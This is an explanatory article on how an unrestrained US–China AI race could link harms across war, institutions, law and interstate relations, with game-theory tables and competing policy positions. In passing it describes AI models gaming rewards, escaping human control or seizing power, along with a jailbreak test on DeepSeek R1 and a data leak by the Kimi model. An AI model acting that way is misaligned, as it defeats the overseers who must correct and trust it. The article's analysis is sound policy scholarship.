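# Linked global risks of unrestrained AI development: war, weakened institutions, conflicting laws and damaged relations between states

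## What a cascade of AI risks would be

A cascade of AI risks is a sequence in which harm in one domain makes harm in another more likely or worse. Suppose hackers use an AI model to break into a power company, the country's government blames a rival state, and the two governments stop warning each other about dangerous models. The security failure has then damaged relations between the states, which makes the next failure harder to prevent. Fear of such cascades is common in the debate over competition in AI, especially between the United States and China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a 2026 study of AI in biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military use, attributes the danger to how capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them. Some critics argue that restraint is the greater danger, and others argue that people overstate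 the AI race.

### Frontier models and their builders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so every model eventually loses the label as newer ones surpass it. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse scientific data, draft plans and operate other programs, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as spotting tumours on a scan. Many of these abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an intruder find them before the company does.

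Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, though the boundaries are loose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as AI at the level of the most competent humans, and notes that a few researchers think it has already arrived. The paper also explains why superintelligence might follow quickly. AI systems already do a good deal of the engineering for new AI systems. If better systems speed up that work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy.

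In American politics, "superintelligence" also has a looser meaning. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so an official who says "SI" may well mean today's models.

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore largely decide which safeguards a model carries and who may use it, choices that might seem to belong to governments.

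### Where the computing power lies

Developers make models more capable largely by training them on more data with more computing power, so the location of AI chips is a rough guide to who can build the next generation. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025, but cautions that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who owns or uses it, because some owners are based in other countries and many rent out capacity through cloud services.

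Estimates based on where AI chips end up show a wider gap. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taipei news report on the same data, puts the American share of newly acquired computing power at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

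The gap is wider when computing power is counted by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's total. Even the top of the range is small compared with the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at around 20 million. The same analysis estimates that OpenAI itself used only 10% to 15% of world supply at the end of 2025, so the firms that build frontier models are far from using all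 the chips.

A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments can use this bottleneck to apply pressure, but it also ties the contest over AI to the older dispute over Taiwan's status.

### Degrees of restraint

Unrestrained development means building and releasing ever more capable AI without binding rules on pace, capability or safety that rivals also accept. It is a matter of degree, since governments and companies already impose some limits.

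Export controls, which forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, are the most forceful example of restraint, but governments can loosen them quickly. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would permit sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chip to China. A month later the Commerce Department's export office issued a rule allowing licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Some American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the developers have their own policies. The United Nations panel found that leading firms had begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but the firms define those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

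None of these restraints meets the definition's last condition, that rivals also accept the limit. China never agreed to the chip controls, a state law does not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and a company can rewrite its own threshold. The United States and China have jointly accepted only more modest measures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel may well prevent a misunderstanding, but it leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. The opposite of unrestrained development would be coordinated pacing, an agreed and verified slowing of frontier AI development by several developers or states.

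### The four domains

The harms in question fall into four domains: military and cyber security, international institutions, law, and relations between pairs of states.

The central military concept is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first in a crisis. AI might upset this stability by locating an enemy's hidden submarines and missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of this could make a government quick to strike. Two ideas from the study of war help explain why fear can have this effect. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. A commitment problem arises when a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, which can tempt a worried rival to fight while it still has a chance.

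International institutions are the bodies and agreements through which states manage shared problems. Governance erosion is the loss of authority, participation or compliance in them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several AI meetings within roughly six weeks, including a G7 summit where AI executives joined the leaders' table and a first UN dialogue on AI governance for all 193 member states, but attendance is a poor measure of authority. For example, states might agree to report serious AI accidents to a common office. If one large state then withheld its reports because they would reveal what its models can do, and others followed, the office would stay open but receive little useful information. Erosion is a decline from an earlier, better condition, so the 118 countries that, by a UN count, take no part in the main discussions of AI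 governance are a different problem, since most of them were never included.

Legal fragmentation is the growth of separate rules on the same matter that leave gaps, overlap or conflict. If one country requires a developer to give its regulator the full technical record of an accident, and another forbids sending that record abroad, a developer that operates in both must break one of the laws. The United Nations panel already sees "fundamentally contradictory rules" in some national AI legislation.

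Relations between pairs of states, whether rivals or allies, cover trade, diplomacy and trust. This domain overlaps with the others. An export control, for example, is a legal rule with a security purpose that irritates the country it targets, and anyone looking for cascades has to take care not to count it as three successive harms.

### Common cause, chain and loop

Harms that turn up together can have quite different structures, and only some of them are cascades.

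A common cause is one factor that produces several harms without any of them causing the others. Say a developer releases a model that is far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. Break-ins rise, and in the same months a safety law written for weaker models turns out not to cover the new one. Stopping the break-ins would not fix the law. A common cause can still be very dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three at once. If each rose by half, the risk would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as high, even though none of the three had affected the others.

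In a causal chain, one event causes the next. A short chain began in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled the models for every customer within hours, so Americans lost access too. To count as a cascade across domains, the chain would need a further link, such as an allied government turning away from American suppliers because of the shutdown.

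A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and strengthens or weakens it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing toward superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Americans who told the story would then see it come true and have a better reason to hurry than before. Loops can also reduce danger. After a frightening accident, two governments might agree to share warnings, which would make the next accident less dangerous.

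The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024), a manual for studying crises that interact, draws chains as dominoes along a timeline and loops as cycles. Drawing these links is easier than finding evidence for them, and timing alone is not enough evidence. In an invented example, half of all years bring rapid model releases. In a fast year the chance of a major cyberattack is 60%, and so is the chance that some state quits an AI agreement. In a slow year each chance is 20%. The attacks don't influence the withdrawals. Yet over a long period, a state will quit in 50% of the years that have an attack and in only 33% of the years that don't, which looks like a chain. Among fast years alone, the difference disappears, because the chance that a state quits is 60% with or without an attack.

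To show a chain, researchers therefore have to hold the shared factor constant or document the link itself, using orders, minutes or testimony from officials who acted because of the earlier harm. Cases where the first harm was prevented also help. If the second harm still occurred and was just as bad, the first probably did not cause it. Showing a loop also requires evidence that the last effect in the sequence changed whatever began it. One rise in Chinese spending after one rise in American spending is at most half of a loop. Anticipation makes both chains and loops harder to identify, because a response can come before the harm, as when a government bans exports because it expects an attack.

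The distinction affects how the harms can be stopped. Harms with a common cause should be addressed at their source, while a chain of harms can be interrupted at any link. A loop ends only if at least one party stops responding to the other, which a security dilemma makes difficult.

### Three positions

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing sets off linked failures, and that a race to superintelligence could end in defeat by a rival, in war, or in the loss of human control over AI. Bessent sees holding back as the greater danger. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan,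 2026) argues that the race is overstated. It builds on the comparison of AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and argues that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

Much of the disagreement is about how much advantage a lead would give. If the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the others, coming second would be a disaster, and it would be reasonable to fear it. If spies can copy the advance, or if societies take years to put it to use, a lead of some months matters much less. The camps also disagree about how competition affects safety. It may produce a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep lowering their safety standards for fear of losing to a rival with fewer. Or a country with a comfortable lead may be able to use part of it to make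 AI safe, as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. Other disputes are about whether trouble in one domain spreads to others or is contained by institutions and laws, whether states that distrust each other could agree to slow down, and how either would know that the other had.

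## The view that racing sets off linked failures

People who hold this view usually concede that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate the others, but they argue that racing to build it would still be a poor way to stay safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that rushing makes defeat, war and loss of control over AI all harder to avoid.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

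At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that the winner will be the United States, even if an American sprint draws China into the race.

The argument about war draws partly on the security dilemma and the temptation to attack a rising rival early, but it adds two points specific to AI. First, competition speeds up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state losing ground might even let a machine decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Second, analysts can't measure what another country's AI models can do as precisely as they can count its missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is stronger, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

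Loss of control begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A race leaves less time to work on this problem and draws money and staff away from safety research. It also makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to cooperate on that research, and encourages secrecy, so the public hears less about the risks. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one determines how much risk everybody faces.

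Much of this argument is reasoning about incentives. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that figure doesn't show how much racing changes the odds.

The dangers can worsen one another. A government that fears defeat has a motive both to attack its rival and to skimp on safety, and officials who think defeat worse than catastrophe might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. But one danger can also fall as another rises. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

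Two of the three authors had already made a broader case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophes that racing would make more likely:

- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- Someone uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until its systems bring one another down.
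- People hand over power to AI little by little until they can't take it back.

The paper calls the risks independent, meaning that each rests on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. The events could still influence each other. For the most part, though, racing is a common cause with several effects, and only the breakdown of weakened systems is itself a cascade. The paper also assumes that racing trades safety for speed, and refers readers to earlier work for the reasons.

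### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the beliefs behind such a project are also the reasons to avoid it. The first belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, put their survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman state both beliefs as assumptions and examine what follows.

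If superintelligence can overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival has to regard an American project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on the data centres, before the project is finished, may then look like the smaller risk. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, none of them attractive:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and America has no reason to hurry.
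- America might hide the project, but something so large would be hard to conceal.
- The rival might think it can win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Tight security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control more likely and more harmful. A system that can defeat the world's armies is about as dangerous as a technology can be if it escapes. A lead also becomes decisive only if the system improves too quickly for others to catch up, and that speed leaves less time to develop controls. Even a controllable system would give whoever commanded it, perhaps one company or one agency, a decisive advantage over everybody else in the country. A project meant to protect democracy could therefore end it by making a successful coup much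 easier.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers. To take invented numbers, a state with an 80% chance of getting past each would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three, even if none of these dangers caused the next.

The remaining question is whether states can avoid the race. Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this version in order to reject it. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The numbers below are scores for one state, and higher is better.

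| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma in Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the second set of scores, a state needs little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. But this threshold depends on how bad it would be to win. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half, and if it scored more than 10, the game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

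Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The state sees a 10% chance that its own system will escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead, even though this risks everyone's survival. It would change its decision only if it were convinced that China was much less likely to build one. The trap as a whole applies only to people who believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Anyone who expects AI's benefits to spread slowly can reject it, but also loses the main reason to race.

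### War as a second-order harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. In a biological attack, for example, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the harm is mass injury and death.

Geopolitical conflict is the only one of the six that Chin calls a second-order risk, meaning an unintended consequence of some earlier effect. A simpler example is automation that causes mass unemployment, which in turn causes political breakdown. With geopolitical conflict, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until almost any incident can set off a crisis that ends in war. The hazard is the tension itself, so no model has to malfunction or fall into the wrong hands.

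Restrictions on a dangerous model could stop a biological attack early in its development, but they would do little to prevent a war that grew out of the race itself. To prevent such a war, Chin looks to managing relations between states. The historical parallel is the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry made the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger than their local causes alone would have. The precedent is mixed because the superpowers never fought each other directly.

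Chin analyses the six risks separately but suggests some links between them. Chin lists more international conflict as a possible result of a cyberattack, and imagines one "polycrisis" in which a race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Because Chin assigns no probabilities, these paths are useful for finding places to intervene, but a government can't use them to judge how worried to be.

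### The barrel effect

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that a gap in one country's AI rules could become a danger to every country. It compares AI law to a wooden barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest stave. Researchers at Chinese institutes wrote most of it, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project. Models and data cross borders easily, but investigators have no standard procedure for collecting evidence abroad. Strict rules in most countries may therefore give limited protection against someone working from a country with weaker ones.

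The image of linked failures fits some dangers better than others. A criminal can run a downloaded model almost anywhere, so a small country's lax rules can matter a lot for fraud or hacking. But few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, so the gaps in rules that matter most for accidents during development are in the United States and China. The report counts roughly 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but a rising total doesn't show that lax rules in one country caused harm in another.

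The World Internet Conference report also argues that export controls and zero-sum thinking leave countries less able and less willing to deal with AI risks together.

A year later the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning in an essay signed Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) describes risks that cross borders and set off chain reactions. The essay says criminals used AI in 2026 to break into water and power systems in several cities, and that tracing the attacks involved several countries. It warns that military AI shortens the time for decisions, so a machine's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. It also says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

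The essay also connects law to security. When flaws appeared in widely used open-source models in 2026, companies in dozens of countries suffered damage, and incompatible disclosure rules delayed the response. Meanwhile, export controls and exclusive clubs of states were eroding trust between the major powers, which delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. 青原 doesn't name the cities or the models, so these cases are weak evidence by themselves. 青原 also blames "certain countries" that impose export controls, but doesn't mention anything China might have done to damage trust.

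According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay may express only the journal's own view. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which suggests that someone can believe in linked risks without wanting a pause. It recommends starting with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust.

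### The chain from end to end

Damaged relations may also keep institutions weak. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that governments may remain unsure about superintelligence until very late. By then, relations may be too bad, and AI may be advancing too fast, for governments to set up adequate rules.

Together, these works suggest that failures in the four domains form a loop, each leading to the next, although none of them contains an argument for the whole loop.

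| Arrow | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry → haste | Each state fears that the other will win | Rendall and colleagues argue for it, but doubt that China is racing yet |
| Haste → unsafe AI | Safety work gets less time and money | Rendall and colleagues argue for it; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume it |
| Unsafe AI → harm abroad | Models and attacks cross borders | The World Internet Conference report asserts it without tracing a case |
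| Harm abroad → crisis | Leaders have little time and may misjudge | Chin sketches it; 青原 asserts it |
| Crisis → distrust | Governments blame each other and share less | Mostly an assumption; 青原 blames export controls for the distrust |
| Distrust → weaker institutions | Too little goodwill remains for joint rules | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues for it |
| Weaker institutions → conflicting laws | Each state writes its own rules | Mostly an assumption; 青原 also points to differences in values and priorities |
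| Conflicting laws → slower response | Companies and officials can't share warnings quickly | 青原 reports unnamed cases from 2026 |
| Slower response → more rivalry | Greater damage causes greater fear | An assumption, needed to close the loop |

The first two arrows have the most detailed arguments behind them, as does a direct path from rivalry to war that requires no accident. Neither Rendall and colleagues nor Katzke and Futerman argue that conflicting laws make things worse, so the lower half of the table has less support.

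The harms in the table may also share causes instead of following one another in a single chain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which asks how smaller conflicts could add to the danger from AI, finds the same factors in several of its pathways, including shorter decision times, the great powers' sense of threat and the erosion of norms. Any of these factors could cause several of the harms.

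### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a major cyberattack, the collapse of an AI agreement and a military clash each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that the agreement has a 40% chance of collapsing in a year with an attack, and that a clash has a 50% chance of happening in a year with both an attack and a collapse. The chance of all three is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%, which is 20 times as high even though each event still has a 10% chance overall.

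A common cause can produce the same figure without a cascade. Suppose that 15.3% of years are years of intense racing, in which each harm has a 50.7% chance, and that in all other years each has a 2.6% chance. Within either kind of year, the harms have no effect on one another. Each still happens in about 10% of years overall, and all three coincide in about 2%. As in the chain, the agreement collapses in 40% of years with an attack, and a clash occurs in 50% of years with both, so the correlation is just as strong.

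If the cyberattacks lead to the agreement's collapse, preventing them would lower its chance of collapse from 10% to about 6.7%, the rate in years without an attack. If the attacks and the collapse only share a common cause, the chance would stay at 10%.

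## The view that holding back is the greater danger

People who think restraint is the greater danger argue that a country can't end the AI race by dropping out of it. They expect rivals to keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and the state with the most capable AI to gain military and economic power over the rest. In their view, the leading country would have time to make AI safe and could influence the rules other countries adopt. If a more careful country slowed down alone, they argue, a less careful one would develop the technology anyway, and the total danger would increase.

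### Who makes the case

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, made an early and ambitious version of this case in 2024. It proposed a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's top priority rating for their supplies.

The Trump administration shares the goal but mostly leaves the work to private firms. Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight in January 2025. Six months later, the administration released America's AI Action Plan, a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny, and an order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September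 2026 for developers to slow down together, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the administration flatly rejected the industry's calls and cited the race with China. Trump also called the executives' fears a hoax. Anyone who believes that has little reason not to race, so his version of the argument doesn't need the claim that a lead brings safety.

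Bessent takes the risks more seriously. In an interview on *The Axios Show*, he called for "safe acceleration" and said that if AI executives feared losing control of their models, "then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise said he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, though he accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer competitors. Both remarks fit badly with the case for speed, because a laboratory that slows down by itself falls behind its competitors, some of which are Chinese.

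The most uncompromising version of this view comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible while denying China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent. They also consider the administration's Action Plan too mild and complain that it mentions China only twice.

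### Whether rivals would stop

Events in September 2026 gave some support to the first step of the argument. China's foreign ministry objected to the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Hsiao (2026) also reports, in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, that Chinese state media called the proposal a containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

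Dodge and Hochberg argue that a Chinese signature on a treaty would make things worse because only the United States would be restrained. They say American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms could ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements, and they doubt that inspectors could check compliance with limits on AI. The German case, however, concerns enforcement rather than detection, since by their own account the other governments knew of the violations and lacked the will to act.

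In July Dodge and Hochberg wrote that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind, would gain from slowing everyone else down, and intends to cheat. That claim fits poorly with what happened two months later, when American executives asked for a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the idea. A government that planned to cheat on a treaty would have had good reason to welcome the proposal.

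The refusal may not last either. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks China's reaction probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### What a lead would bring

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the most detailed case for a lead in AI. Its best evidence that more capable AI brings power is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The company also fears that AI could free authoritarian governments from their long-standing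 need for large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression.

The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Allies side with the United States, which strengthens its lead, and democracies write the rules for AI.

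In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster. Its hackers have reached more of the world's critical infrastructure, and its companies sell cheap, good-enough systems in poorer countries. Because the two scenarios differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much of the better outcome comes from the lead itself. Neither includes a disaster caused by an American model, and no third scenario considers both countries slowing down. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs as articles of faith. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially from tighter limits on them.

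Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This difference matters for crime and terrorism, especially when anyone can download the model. It is much less relevant to loss of control, because the most capable models may be the most dangerous in that respect, and those are American.

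The claim about influence is harder to test. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May 2026 Bessent said he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, and that America would set out its own practices and values and "roll those out to the world". The two governments later set up a dialogue, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). But Brown reports that Bessent gave another reason for Beijing's interest in the Axios interview. He said Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were until events such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If fear of such events led them to talk, the American lead may have had little to do with it.

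### A choice between two states

A simple game can illustrate the argument that restraint by one side raises the total risk. The United States and China each choose to hold back or speed up. In each cell below, the first score is for the United States and the second is for China. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
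| United States speeds up | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By speeding up, the United States scores 80 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 40 instead of 10 if China speeds up. Speeding up is the better choice whatever China does, as long as leading alone scores higher than joint restraint and a close race scores higher than falling behind. Dodge and Hochberg fear that a treaty meant to achieve joint restraint (the top left cell) would leave the United States holding back while China speeds up (the top right).

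China can draw the same conclusion from the table, however. If both governments act on it, they score 40 each when they could have had 60. Only one side can score 80, and a government that expects to do so has to explain why its rival wouldn't speed up too. Anthropic, Dodge and Hochberg answer that a government can keep its rival too short of chips to speed up very much.

The advice changes if winning a reckless race could itself be a disaster. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 30% chance of a loss of control that leaves both with a score of zero. Every average score then falls by 30%, except in the cell where both hold back.

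| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 7, 56 |
| United States speeds up | 56, 7 | 28, 28 |

The United States now does better to hold back if China holds back, by 60 to 56, but it should still speed up if China speeds up, by 28 to 7. If China holds back, holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster passes 25%, because speeding up alone then scores less than 60 (80 × 0.75 = 60). Two people who agree on every score in the first table could therefore disagree about a joint slowdown if one puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the other at 30%, though both would oppose a unilateral one.

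Holding back alone makes sense under stronger assumptions. Suppose falling behind were no worse than a close race, so both scored 40 before allowing for disaster, and a second racer increased the chance of disaster from 30% to 50%. Holding back while China raced would then score 28, and joining in would score 20.

Anthropic's position makes sense in the second table, because a company can want to stay ahead for as long as the race lasts and still want everyone to slow down together. Four months after the company published its case for a commanding lead, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to stop competing for technical supremacy. He said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and he wanted common standards among democracies and negotiations with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause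 on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against delay by the United States alone.

The two aims may still conflict. Both tables treat the countries as equals, but a freeze would preserve whatever lead existed when it began. If joint restraint were worth only 50 to China, because it would remain in second place, China would do better to speed up and score 56. Anthropic holds that safety talks are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead. That may be true of talks about testing methods, but a large lead could be an obstacle to a freeze.

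### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic cites estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Bessent describes many Chinese models as 80% to 90% as powerful as American ones. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

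Anthropic attributes the difference largely to evasion. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Chinese firms also rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which American law allows because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Some also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation.

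Copying weakens the case for a sprint. If a follower can reproduce much of an advance within months and at a fraction of the cost, the leader's spending speeds up AI development in both countries, and a rival that couldn't copy the work might try to sabotage it instead. Anthropic replies that the United States can close the routes to copying, and that a lead in chips would then grow by itself. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, which yield better training methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. But Anthropic's argument depends on governments enforcing controls much better than they have so far. Trump's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China loosens those controls, which shows that people who think America must win disagree about how to do it.

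Dodge and Hochberg are more optimistic. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. In a note at the end of their paper, they disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing these estimates and that they edited it.

### What a lead is spent on

Even a long lead improves safety only if somebody uses the extra time to be more careful. A developer 18 months ahead could take six months to test a model and still be a year in front. In Anthropic's better scenario, though, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody is giving up much of it for caution. Dodge and Hochberg want to go as fast as possible, which would leave no time for such delays.

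Anthropic argues that a close race would make matters worse, because companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, but a lead over China wouldn't relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another, and in the better scenario several of them are competing at the frontier.

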